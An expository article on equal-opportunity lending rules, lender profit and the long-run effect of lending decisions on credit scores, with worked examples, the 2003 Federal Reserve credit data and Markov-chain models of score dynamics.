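# Equal opportunity, lender profit and long-run credit outcomes when lending decisions change the population

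## What is an equal-opportunity lending rule, and what is feedback?

In every group of applicants, an equal-opportunity lending rule approves the same share of those who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this criterion for yes-or-no decisions based on a prediction and tested it on American credit scores. The criterion describes a single round of decisions, but repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, and the borrower may apply again with the new score. Feedback is this effect of lending decisions on later scores and therefore on later decisions. Because of feedback, a rule that looks fair when a lender adopts it may look more or less fair after several rounds, and the lender's profit may also rise or fall.

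### Why a profit-seeking lender uses a cut-off

Suppose a lender knows one thing about each applicant, a credit score x, and knows from experience what fraction of people at each score repay. Call that fraction ρ(x), the repayment probability, and suppose it rises with the score. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 − c, a default costs it c, and a refusal has no effect on its accounts. The expected profit from lending to someone at score x is then

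ρ(x)(1 − c) − (1 − ρ(x))c = ρ(x) − c.

The lender gains on average when an applicant's repayment probability ρ(x) is above the break-even point c, and loses when it is below. If the lender has enough money for everyone, one loan doesn't prevent another, so it maximises profit by approving every applicant whose ρ(x) is at least c. Since ρ(x) rises with the score, the lender can apply this rule as a single cut-off score for everybody. Some papers call this rule MaxUtil or UTILMAX.

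Setting the gain from a repaid loan at 1 − c and the loss from a default at c is only a choice of units. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write u₊ for the lender's profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, for its profit on a default, which puts the break-even point at −u₋/(u₊ − u₋). A lender that earns $1 on a good loan and loses $4 on a bad one breaks even at 80 per cent. Hardt and colleagues use a break-even point of 82 per cent, which means that a loan to someone who defaults costs about four and a half times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid.

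Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that once the lender knows the score, knowing the applicant's group does not improve the prediction. The single cut-off depends on this assumption, which real scores only roughly satisfy.

### Two groups of a hundred applicants

Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, for instance by race. Group A starts with higher scores than group B (Liu and colleagues use the letters the other way round). The invented example below has 100 applicants in each group and three score bands.

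| Score band | Repayment probability | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 70 | 63 | 30 | 27 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | | 100 | 75 | 100 | 50 |

The qualification rate of a group is the share of its members who would repay, here 75 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. If π(x) is the share of a group at score x, the qualification rate is

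Q = Σ π(x)ρ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores.

Let the break-even point be 0.6. On average, a loan then earns 0.3 in the strong band, loses 0.1 in the middle band and loses 0.4 in the weak band. The profit-maximising lender approves only the strong band, which has 70 people in group A and 30 in group B, and makes a total profit of 30.

Of the 75 people in group A who would repay, 63 get a loan. In group B it is 27 out of 50. These shares, 84 and 54 per cent, are the true positive rates of the two groups. With τ(x) for the probability that the lender approves someone at score x, the formula is

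TPR = Σ π(x)ρ(x)τ(x) / Q.

The lender has treated everyone with the same score alike, but a reliable borrower in group B is still much less likely to get a loan than one in group A. This is because nearly half of group B's reliable borrowers are in score bands where half or more of the other applicants default, and the lender cannot tell which applicants are reliable.

Equal opportunity is the requirement that TPR(A) = TPR(B), or, written as probabilities,

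Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B).

The lender could meet it by turning away good applicants in group A, but each of those brings in 0.3. It is cheaper to lower group B's cut-off and take in the middle band, at a loss of 0.1 a head. That adds 15 repaid loans and brings group B to 42 out of 50, which is 84 per cent. (With finely graded scores the lender would usually move both cut-offs, group A's up a little and group B's down.)

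Demographic parity instead requires the lender to approve the same share of all applicants in each group, whether or not they would repay. The approval rate, Σ π(x)τ(x), must be equal in A and B. The most profitable way to do this here is to approve 60 applicants in each group, which means refusing ten randomly chosen strong applicants in group A.

| Rule | Approved, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | Profit | Price of fairness |
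|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 70 and 30 | 84% and 54% | 30 | none |
| Equal opportunity | 70 and 60 | 84% and 84% | 27 | 10% |
| Demographic parity | 60 and 60 | 72% and 84% | 24 | 20% |

The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable profit that the lender gives up to meet the constraint.

Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity is that it can rule out even perfectly accurate lending. In this example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve the 75 applicants in group A and the 50 in group B who will repay. That would break demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups. Equal opportunity also gives the lender a reason to predict better, because the lender bears the cost of failing to identify group B's reliable borrowers. It places no condition on people who would default. Without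 perfect foresight, the lender in the example approves 7 of the 25 future defaulters in group A (28 per cent) and 18 of the 50 in group B (36 per cent). Equalised odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, would require those rates to match as well.

Equal opportunity only partly fits American law. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that courts generally expect a comparison of approval rates among qualified applicants, which is close to what the criterion measures. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits using an applicant's protected group in a credit decision, which a lender does if it sets a separate cut-off for each group. They add a more basic worry that the criterion depends on the quality of the repayment record behind it. Equal opportunity takes each group's qualification rate as given, so if past lending helped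 to produce a low rate in group B, the criterion does not correct for that.

### Feedback: the same score, three different futures

Suppose three people, two in group B and one in group A, each have a score of 620, which is in the middle band. Under the equal-opportunity rule from the table, the lender approves the two in group B and refuses the one in group A. One borrower repays, and her score rises by 50 points to 670. The other stops paying, and his score falls by 100 points to 520. The refused applicant stays at 620. At the next application, the borrower at 670 may clear the cut-off for either group, and the borrower at 520 will probably clear neither. The lender is now applying the same rule to applicants whose scores have changed because of its earlier loans.

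The steps of 50 and 100 points are made up. A model of feedback needs some such numbers, and the assumptions that supply them are its dynamics. In Liu and colleagues' model, a borrower's score goes up by a fixed amount after repayment and down by another fixed amount after default, apart from adjustments at the ends of the scale. With the numbers above, the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

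50ρ(x) − 100(1 − ρ(x)) = 150ρ(x) − 100,

which is positive only if the repayment probability is above two-thirds. In the middle band, where it is one half, a loan lowers the score by 25 points on average, so a loan that serves equal opportunity can leave the people who receive it worse off.

In the same model, being refused a loan does not change an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues grant that a refusal may lower a real score, but they judge the effect small next to that of a default. They also sketch a version in which refusal has its own effect, for settings where being turned down damages a person's later chances. Whether refusal affects scores matters more when lending is repeated over many rounds, because the population may then settle into a stationary distribution, a spread of scores that stays the same from round to round, and that distribution depends on how scores change in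 each round.

### Selective labels are a different problem

Refusing people also limits the lender's data, an effect that is easy to confuse with feedback. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so its records contain outcomes only for approved applicants. Researchers call this selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome).

The profit-maximising lender in the example has made 30 loans in group B, of which 27 were repaid. It does not know that 23 of the applicants it refused would also have repaid, so it cannot calculate its true positive rate, which is 54 per cent. Every good borrower in its records is one it approved. Card issuers usually try to fill in the missing information by reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved. Kumar and colleagues warn that a lender who measures fairness only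 on the loans it made can get misleading or harmful results.

Most real lenders face both selective labels and feedback. Selective labels are a problem with the lender's records, which would be incomplete even if no one's score ever changed. Feedback changes the borrowers themselves, so knowing what every refused applicant would have done would not stop it. Assuming that the lender knows the true ρ(x) for every score, as in the example above, removes selective labels so that feedback can be studied by itself.

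### The data behind most of the studies

American lenders may not, as a rule, ask about race on applications for credit other than mortgages, so records that link credit scores to race are rare. Congress ordered a study in 2003, which led to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Its staff took the anonymised credit records of 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, as of 30 June 2003, with an update on 31 December 2004. They matched these to the race that people had given when applying for a Social Security card. Hardt and colleagues took their score distributions and default rates from this source, which became the usual starting point for simulations of lending. The scores are TransUnion's own TransRisk scores, though papers often call them FICO scores, after the best-known brand.

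The Federal Reserve converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100, so 50 is the middle of the population. It counted a person as defaulting if, over the 18 months, any of their accounts fell at least 90 days behind or they got a new collection account or adverse public record. It also measured default on newly opened accounts alone, excluding account types that tend to be reported to the bureau only when something has gone wrong.

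| Group | Mean score (rank) | In the lowest fifth of scores | Default on any account | Default on new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 | 12.3% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| White | 54.0 | 16.3% | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| Hispanic | 38.2 | 30.1% | 42.0% | 4.7% |
| Black | 25.6 | 52.6% | 65.9% | 10.5% |
| Whole sample | 50.1 | 20.2% | 28.0% | 3.4% |

A modeller has to choose between the last two columns, which differ widely. On the any-account measure, the qualification rate is about 77 per cent for white people and 34 per cent for Black people; on new accounts it is about 97 and 90 per cent. Hardt and colleagues chose any-account default because its higher default rates show the differences between fairness criteria more clearly. They note that a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, goes with an 18 per cent chance of default on some account but only about a 2 per cent chance on a given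 new loan. Simulations that use the any-account figures therefore model lending that is much riskier than ordinary lending.

Default rates on new accounts also suffer from selective labels, because they cover only people who opened accounts. In the lowest fifth of scores, only 17.9 per cent of people opened such an account in the second half of 2003, and about 16 per cent of those accounts went bad. The Federal Reserve assumed that lenders had picked the better risks, and reasoned that the rate would have been higher if they had lent to more people at those scores. About a fifth of the original sample had no usable score, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

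A given score also does not mean quite the same thing for everyone. According to the Federal Reserve, 65.9 per cent of Black people defaulted on some account, compared with the 60.3 per cent predicted from their TransRisk scores. The assumption that repayment probability depends only on score is therefore slightly wrong, and it makes group B's prospects look better than they are.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit files to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and reproduced the 2007 findings. In 2020 the mean VantageScore, another commercial credit score, was 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Even among people with no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average. Equal opportunity addresses this gap, which makes Black people who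 go on to repay look like worse risks than white people who do.

The 2007 data supply a simulation's starting scores and default rates. They also contain some evidence on how scores change. Over the 18 months, scores rose for 71 per cent of people in the lowest tenth of scores but only 23 per cent of those in the highest tenth. These changes reflect all causes together, so a modeller still has to assume how much of the change results from a loan, a default or a refusal.

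A survey by Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes studies of fairness at one point in time from studies that follow a population as decisions change it. Equal opportunity and demographic parity, as defined above, measure fairness at one point in time. Does a lending rule that is fair today lead to a fair and prosperous population later, and what does it cost the lender?

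## What does equal opportunity do to profit and to credit scores in a single round?

A lender that adopts equal opportunity has to approve some applicants it expects to lose money on or refuse some it expects to profit from, and usually it does both. In the example with two groups of a hundred applicants, the lender only lowered group B's cut-off, because the score bands were too coarse for doing both to be more profitable. With finer scores, a short calculation gives the most profitable combination.

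### How the constraint ties the two cut-offs together

Suppose a lender already approves the same share of would-be repayers (the true positive rate) in both groups. Let r(A) be the repayment probability of applicants exactly at group A's cut-off, g(A) group A's share of all applicants, and Q(A) its qualification rate, with r(B), g(B) and Q(B) defined likewise for group B. The lender then lowers both cut-offs just enough to raise the true positive rate by one percentage point in each group, which keeps the two rates equal.

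In group A, the lender has to reach another hundredth of the would-be repayers, who make up g(A)Q(A) of all applicants. Only a fraction r(A) of the people at the cut-off repay, so it has to approve 0.01 × g(A)Q(A)/r(A) more of them. Each brings in r(A) − c on average, where c is the break-even point. The profit from group A therefore changes by

0.01 × g(A)Q(A) × (1 − c/r(A)),

and the profit from group B by the same expression with B in place of A. If the two changes add up to more than zero, the lender should keep lowering the cut-offs. If they add up to less than zero, it has gone too far. The best pair of cut-offs is where they cancel:

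g(A)Q(A)(1 − c/r(A)) + g(B)Q(B)(1 − c/r(B)) = 0.

Unless the profit-maximising cut-offs already satisfy equal opportunity, one term is negative and the other positive. The lender therefore lowers the cut-off for the group that had the lower true positive rate under profit-maximising, normally group B, until the last person it approves is expected to lose it money. It also raises the other group's cut-off and refuses people who would have been profitable.

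Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, derive this condition as the first step of a study of what happens when a lender reapplies the rule every round. Their version is equivalent to

w(A)/r(A) + w(B)/r(B) = 1/c,

where w(A) is the share of all would-be repayers who belong to group A, and w(B) the share who belong to group B. The break-even point is thus a kind of average (a harmonic mean) of the repayment probabilities at the two cut-offs, and the bigger group with more repayers dominates it.

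The weights can be very unequal. In a simulation on the 2003 credit scores, Zhang and colleagues use a population that is 12 per cent Black and 88 per cent white, with repayment rates of 34 and 76 per cent, so Black applicants make up only about 6 per cent of the would-be repayers. Suppose the lender breaks even at 82 per cent and has raised the white cut-off slightly, so that the last white applicant it approves has an 83 per cent chance of repaying. For the condition to hold, the last Black applicant it approves must have about a 68 per cent chance of repaying, which is 14 points below break-even.

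The same reasoning works for demographic parity, except that the lender has to approve extra applicants in proportion to each group's size, whether or not they would repay. The condition becomes g(A)r(A) + g(B)r(B) = c, where the left side is an average weighted only by group size.

All this assumes that the lender uses a cut-off in each group, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it should. Suppose a lender approves some people with low scores while refusing others in the same group with higher scores. It can replace the low scorers with just enough higher scorers to keep the number of repayers the same. Because higher scorers repay more often, this takes fewer loans and leads to fewer defaults, so profit rises while the true positive rate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also show that each group's cut-off falls or stays the same when either group's qualification rate rises. So under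 the constraint, an applicant's chance of a loan depends partly on how many people in the other group would repay, whereas an unconstrained profit-maximising lender sets each group's cut-off separately.

### What the constraint cost on the 2003 credit scores

Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would keep under each criterion, using the Federal Reserve's score distributions for four racial groups and a break-even repayment rate of 82 per cent.

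| Rule | Share of the best attainable profit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising, with a cut-off for each race | 100% | none |
| One cut-off score for everyone | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

A single cut-off loses a little profit because people with the same score repay at slightly different rates in different groups. Equal opportunity costs less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds, which adds the condition on future defaulters, costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The scores predict default less well for minority groups than for white people, and a lender bound by equalised odds has to treat every group as if it were the group it predicts worst. It also has to randomise some decisions, because no single cut-off per group meets both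 requirements. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use its better information about white applicants.

Under the profit-maximising rule and under a single cut-off, Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than other applicants who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this.

The ranking of the criteria is more informative than the size of the gaps. The 7.2 per cent comes from one scoring model in 2003 and uses the any-account measure of default, which overstates the risk of ordinary lending, so I would not read it as an estimate of what a bank would lose today. The figures also cover only one round. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find conditions under which a fairer rule earns the lender more once scores have responded, and *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*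 (2026) describes the loss as largely temporary.

### The outcome curve

The study by Liu and colleagues is about the borrowers. Write s₊ for the points a borrower gains by repaying and s₋ for the points lost by defaulting. The expected change from a loan at score x, which the earlier example gave for steps of 50 and 100, is then

Δ(x) = s₊ρ(x) − s₋(1 − ρ(x)).

This is positive when the repayment probability ρ(x) is above s₋/(s₊ + s₋), which one can think of as the borrower's own break-even point. The change in a group's mean score is the sum over everyone who gets a loan,

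Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

with π(x) and τ(x), as before, for the group's share at score x and the approval probability there. People the lender refuses contribute nothing.

If the lender approves a group's members from highest to lowest score, plotting Δμ against the share approved gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. The curve starts at zero, and its slope at any point is the Δ(x) of the next person in line. Each person is less likely to repay than the one before, so the slope only decreases. The curve therefore rises to a single peak, where the next person is at the borrower's break-even point, and then falls.

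The table shows the results for group B in the earlier example, where 30 people have a repayment probability of 0.9, 30 have 0.5 and 40 have 0.2. The first column of results uses the earlier score changes of 50 points up for repayment and 100 down for default. The last column uses a larger gain for repayment and a smaller drop for default.

| Approved in group B | Mean change, +50 and −100 | Mean change, +75 and −50 |
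|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 (profit-maximising) | +10.5 | +18.75 |
| 60 of 100 (equal opportunity) | +3.0 | +22.5 |
| Everyone | −25.0 | +12.5 |

Liu and colleagues define two kinds of harm. A lending rule causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score (Δμ < 0), and relative harm if it leaves the group worse off than the profit-maximising rule would, even if the mean score rises. With steps of +50 and −100, equal opportunity causes relative harm in the example because every loan beyond the first thirty lowers the mean. Active harm would begin at an approval rate of about 64 per cent. With steps of +75 and −50, the same thirty extra loans help, and any approval rate between 30 and 75 per cent is better for the group than the profit-maximising one. The lender's rule and the applicants are identical in the two columns, so the different outcomes come from the step sizes.

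If a refusal also changes people's scores, the slope of the curve becomes the next person's score change with a loan minus their score change without one. If refusal lowers scores, the curve starts below zero and peaks at a higher lending rate. Liu and colleagues show that their results still hold as long as the profit-maximising rule does not lower the group's mean score.

### Why profit-maximising does not lower the mean score

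A default usually costs a lender most of the money it lent, while a repaid loan earns it only the interest. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the lender's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, so anyone the lender expects to profit from can also expect a higher score. Their first result is that a profit-maximising lender cannot lower a group's mean score, because it approves only people above its own break-even point, all of whom have a positive Δ(x).

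The result depends entirely on this assumption, which relates the terms of a loan to the formula of a credit score, two things that have little to do with each other. A lender that charges enough interest to cover many defaults could have a break-even point below the borrower's, and would then profit from some loans that lower scores on average. In the invented example, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.6, while the borrower, who gains 50 points for repaying and loses 100 for defaulting, breaks even at two-thirds. This does no harm only because nobody in the example has a repayment probability between the two.

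The gap between the groups can widen even when mean scores rise. With the same steps, the profit-maximising lender raises group A's mean by 24.5 points and group B's by 10.5, so the gap widens by 14. In Liu and colleagues' model, the harm of wrongful refusals appears in this wider gap, because the refused applicants' own scores don't change.

### When equal opportunity lends too much

The curve rises and then falls, so a fairness constraint that raises group B's approval rate may help the group up to a point and hurt it beyond that. Liu and colleagues prove that both equal opportunity and demographic parity can leave group B better off than under profit-maximising, worse off, or with a lower mean score than it started with. The cut-off condition explains why the outcome depends heavily on group B's size.

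Suppose the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, and the qualification rates are 0.75 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Suppose also that group B's outcome curve crosses zero where the next applicant has a repayment probability of 0.4, and that group A's cut-off at the same true positive rate is 0.85. Raising both true positive rates further would move group B into the region of active harm. The lender would gain in proportion to 0.75 × (1 − 0.8/0.85), or about 0.044, for each member of group A, and lose in proportion to 0.4 × (0.8/0.4 − 1), or 0.4, for each member of group B. If group B is less than about a tenth of the applicants, the gains exceed the losses and the lender raises the rates. Group B's mean score then falls because the lender loses less by over-lending to a small group than by refusing good customers in a large one.

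If group B is larger, the lender must meet the constraint partly by being stricter with group A, and group B's approval rate rises less. For a range of intermediate group sizes, and with suitable score distributions, either criterion leaves group B better off than profit-maximising does.

### When equal opportunity lends too little

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, group B. This happens when the profit-maximising lender approves a smaller share of group B than of group A but has a higher true positive rate in group B. Liu and colleagues give a small example, here with 120 applicants in each group, scores from 1 to 6, and a repayment probability equal to one-sixth of the score. The lender breaks even at a score of 4.

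| Score | Repayment probability | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/6 | 96 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| All | | 120 | 92 | 120 | 68 |

The profit-maximising lender approves everyone with a score of 5, which is 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Group B is worse off by ordinary standards, but its true positive rate is slightly higher, at 60 out of 68 (88.2 per cent) compared with 80 out of 92 (87.0 per cent) in group A. Under equal opportunity, group A is therefore the one short of loans.

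To meet equal opportunity, the lender can either lend at a loss to a few people in group A with a score of 3 or refuse a few people in group B with a score of 5. If the groups are the same size, refusing costs less than half as much, so the lender turns away about one of group B's 72 strong applicants. Lending to that person would have been profitable, and they could have expected their score to rise if the borrower's break-even point is below the lender's.

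The effect is tiny in this example, and it reverses if group B makes up more than about 69 per cent of applicants, because the lender would then prefer to lend more to group A. With finely graded scores, group B's cut-off always goes up, whatever the group's size. The cause is inequality within group B, whose members are either good risks or very bad ones. Hardly any people who would repay are left below its cut-off, whereas group A has a good many in the middle. Demographic parity cannot have this effect, because it equalises approval rates and group B's is lower.

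Neither criterion is always better for group B. Liu and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity causes harm and equal opportunity causes improvement, and cases in which the reverse happens. They also prove that equal opportunity is safer under some fairly special conditions. The two groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with group B's shifted downwards, repayment must rise in a straight line with the score, and approving everyone in group B who scores above the group's average must not lower its mean score. Then, for some range of group sizes, demographic parity lowers group B's mean score while equal opportunity raises it, and whenever demographic parity raises the mean, equal opportunity does too. Under these conditions, the lender can equalise true positive rates by approving a smaller share of group B than of group A, while demographic parity requires equal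 shares.

### The experiment on credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 data, with white borrowers as 82 per cent of the population and Black borrowers as 18 per cent. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a borrower breaks even on average when the probability of repayment is two-thirds. Their theory assumes that this probability is the same for both groups at a given score, but here they let it differ by race to match the data.

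The study compares two kinds of lender. One loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 per cent. For this lender, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit-maximising both raised it by similar amounts. The stricter lender loses ten times as much on a default and breaks even at about 91 per cent. None of the rules caused active harm with this lender, probably because a lender that will not go below 91 per cent refuses many people who could expect a higher score from a loan, so a fairness constraint can increase lending further before it lowers the mean score. Among white borrowers, the constraints mainly reduced the lender's profit.

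I think much of this is due to the choice of data. The repayment probabilities come from default on any account, and 65.9 per cent of Black people in the Federal Reserve's sample had such a default. Lending to all of them would change the mean score by about 75 × 0.341 − 150 × 0.659, or −73 points, so over-lending is an obvious danger. On newly opened accounts the default rate was 10.5 per cent. If that rate held for everyone, lending to the whole group would raise its mean score by about 51 points, and no lending rule could cause active harm. The true rate must be somewhere between the two, since lenders had picked the better risks for new accounts. But the finding that demographic parity lowers Black borrowers' scores depends on the any-account measure.

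### If the lender underestimates group B

So far the lender has known everyone's true repayment probability. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender whose scores for group B are systematically too low. This lender approves fewer people in group B than it would with accurate scores, whether it maximises profit or applies demographic parity. Under equal opportunity, it approves fewer if it also underestimates the group's true positive rate.

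This strengthens the case for a constraint. The profit-maximising lender is further left on the outcome curve than it intends, among applicants who are better risks than their scores suggest, so lending can increase more before it does harm. Whether group B's scores are too low is an empirical question. In the 2003 data they were, if anything, slightly too high, which weakens the case for a constraint.

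### Raising scores directly, within a budget

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative to fairness criteria for a lender that wants to help group B. The lender chooses group B's cut-off to raise the group's mean score as much as possible, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. It lowers the cut-off from its own break-even point towards the borrower's, and stops when it reaches either the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

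In the experiment's setting, the lender that breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment would start with applicants just below 80 per cent and never go below two-thirds. It would nearly break even on the first of these loans, yet a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying can expect to gain 75 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2, or 30 points. A small budget therefore improves scores a lot at first, but each further loan costs the lender more and helps the borrower less.

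This rule avoids both failures. It cannot push group B past the peak, and it never lends less to group B than the profit-maximising rule does, provided the lender's break-even point is the stricter one. But it doesn't depend on group A, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the gap between the groups or about equal treatment of people who would repay. The lender also has to know Δ(x), the effect of a loan on a borrower's score, whereas equal opportunity only requires it to know who repays, which is already hard. If the lender gets Δ(x) wrong, it could lend to people who end up worse off. Liu and colleagues make the same point about regulation, that the proposal's value depends on how accurate its model of outcomes is. They also leave open how to account for the spread of outcomes as well as the mean, which matters because a group's average score can rise while a minority of its members default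 and lose 150 points each.

A less radical alternative is to soften the fairness criterion by adding a penalty to the lender's objective for any difference between the groups' true positive rates. As the penalty grows, the lender's cut-offs move gradually from the profit-maximising ones to those of strict equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues find the same mixture of good and bad outcomes across this range.

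### One round only

Liu and colleagues study only one round of lending because, they say, whoever designs a lending system will usually review it after some time and may redesign it. They add that one could apply the model repeatedly, but that over longer periods changes in the economy might matter more than the lending rule.

Later papers often cite the study for more than its one-step result. Valdrighi and colleagues list it among works showing that fairness imposed "at each round" may fail over the full period or harm the disadvantaged group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cites it for the claim that static fairness methods cannot achieve long-term fairness. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues also credit it with a finding about long-term effects, though their survey of related work correctly describes it as a model of one-step impacts.

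After one round of lending the scores have moved, so the old cut-offs no longer give equal true positive rates and the lender has to work out new ones. Group B's outcome curve has also changed. A rule that lowered the group's mean score in the first round might lower it again in the second, or might approve far fewer people and let the mean recover. Liu and colleagues' theorems don't show which would happen.

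## How does a fixed lending rule lead to a stationary distribution of credit scores?

The simplest case with more than one round is a lender that never changes its rule. In every round it approves the same fraction of people at each score in each group, even as the number of people at each score changes. Under certain conditions, the distribution of scores in each group then converges to a stationary distribution that does not depend on the initial one.

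### From one round to the next

Take someone in group A with score x. The lender may approve or refuse them, and they may be someone who would repay or someone who would default. That makes four combinations, and each can lead to a new score k with its own probability. The chance of moving from x to k is the sum over the four:

P(x, k) = Σ Pr(decision | x) × Pr(would repay or default | x) × Pr(k | x, decision, would repay or default).

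In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024), the probability of moving from one score to another depends on three factors, each of which may differ between groups. The first is the lending rule, τ(x) for approval and 1 − τ(x) for refusal. The second is the repayment probability, ρ(x), or 1 − ρ(x) for default. The third is the dynamics, meaning how the score changes after each decision and outcome. Multiplying the first two factors is correct only if the lender knows nothing about an applicant beyond score and group. Otherwise, among people with the same score, those who would repay would get loans more often than those who would default.

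With πₜ(x) for the share of the group at score x in round t, the next round's shares are

πₜ₊₁(k) = Σ πₜ(x)P(x, k),

where the sum runs over all scores x. Put all the P(x, k) in a table with a row for each present score and a column for each next one, and this becomes a matrix product, πₜ₊₁ = πₜP. A process like this, in which the next score depends only on the present one and the probabilities stay fixed, is a time-homogeneous Markov chain.

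This is a strong assumption for credit, because a person whose score has climbed back to 620 after a default may have different prospects from someone whose score has always been 620. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the assumption can hold if the score already contains all the relevant history.

This invented example has only two scores, Low and High. In both groups, Low applicants repay with probability 0.6 and High applicants with probability 0.9, and the lender breaks even at 0.7. The groups differ only in how scores change over time.

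| Chance per round | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low rises to High without a loan | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Low rises to High with a loan | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| High falls to Low (High applicants always get a loan) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The second row follows from the first. Six in ten Low borrowers repay, and half of those rise as a result, so a loan adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the chance of rising. Defaulting cannot move a Low borrower down, because Low is the lowest group.

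### Where the shares stop changing

A profit-maximising lender approves only High applicants, since a loan to a Low applicant loses 0.1 on average. In group A, a tenth of the Low people then rise each round and a tenth of the High people fall. The share of the group at High, h, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

(1 − h) × chance of rising = h × chance of falling,

which gives h = rise / (rise + fall). For group A that is 0.10/0.20, or 50 per cent, and for group B it is 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent. If the lender approves everyone, the same formula gives 0.40/0.50 and 0.35/0.50.

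| Fixed rule | At High, A and B | Qualification rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to High only | 50% and 25% | 75% and 67.5% | 60% and 33% |
| Lend to everyone | 80% and 70% | 84% and 81% | 100% and 100% |

Lending to everyone is the crudest way to meet equal opportunity. The lender loses money on every loan to a Low applicant but ends up with more High applicants.

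These shares are stationary distributions. In general, a stationary distribution π* is one that the transition probabilities leave as it is:

π* = π*P.

People keep moving between scores after the distribution becomes stationary. When the lender approves only High applicants, 5 in every 100 members of group A rise each round and another 5 fall. By the ergodic theorem, which Pal and Mesikepp (2025) present in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* as a law of large numbers for Markov chains, the fraction of rounds that one person spends at High approaches the group's stationary share of High scores. A member of group B therefore spends about a quarter of the time at High, in spells that average 6.7 rounds, separated by spells at Low that average 20 rounds. In group A, both kinds of spell average 10 rounds.

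A fixed rule can satisfy equal opportunity at first and violate it later, even though the lender always treats people with the same score alike. Suppose half of each group is at High when the lender starts lending to High applicants only. The true positive rate is then 60 per cent in both groups. Group A's rate stays there, but group B's falls to 43 per cent after five rounds and approaches 33 per cent.

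### When the starting point stops mattering

Every Markov chain with finitely many scores has at least one stationary distribution. The chain has to meet two conditions for a population to approach the same stationary distribution from every starting point.

A chain is irreducible if a person at any score has a nonzero probability of reaching any other score in a finite number of rounds. It is aperiodic if returns to a score do not follow a fixed cycle, meaning that the numbers of rounds in which a return is possible have a greatest common divisor of 1.

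Biswas (2022), in *Various Proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains*, gives the simplest chain that breaks the second condition. It has two states, Low and High, and everyone switches state each round. An even split between them is a stationary distribution, but a group that starts entirely at Low moves entirely to High in the next round and alternates forever.

The convergence theorem is that if a finite chain is irreducible and aperiodic, it has exactly one stationary distribution π*, and for any starting distribution π₀

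‖π₀Pᵗ − π*‖ ≤ Cαᵗ,

where C is a positive constant and α is a number between 0 and 1. The bars stand for total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It has a practical meaning, because it is the largest possible difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any set of scores. If the distance is 0.02, the share of the group above any cut-off is within two percentage points of its long-run value.

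The theorem guarantees a steady rate of approach, but the approach can be slow because α may be close to 1. In the two-score example, the distance to the stationary distribution is multiplied each round by 1 − rise − fall, which is 0.8 if the lender approves only High applicants and 0.5 if it approves everyone.

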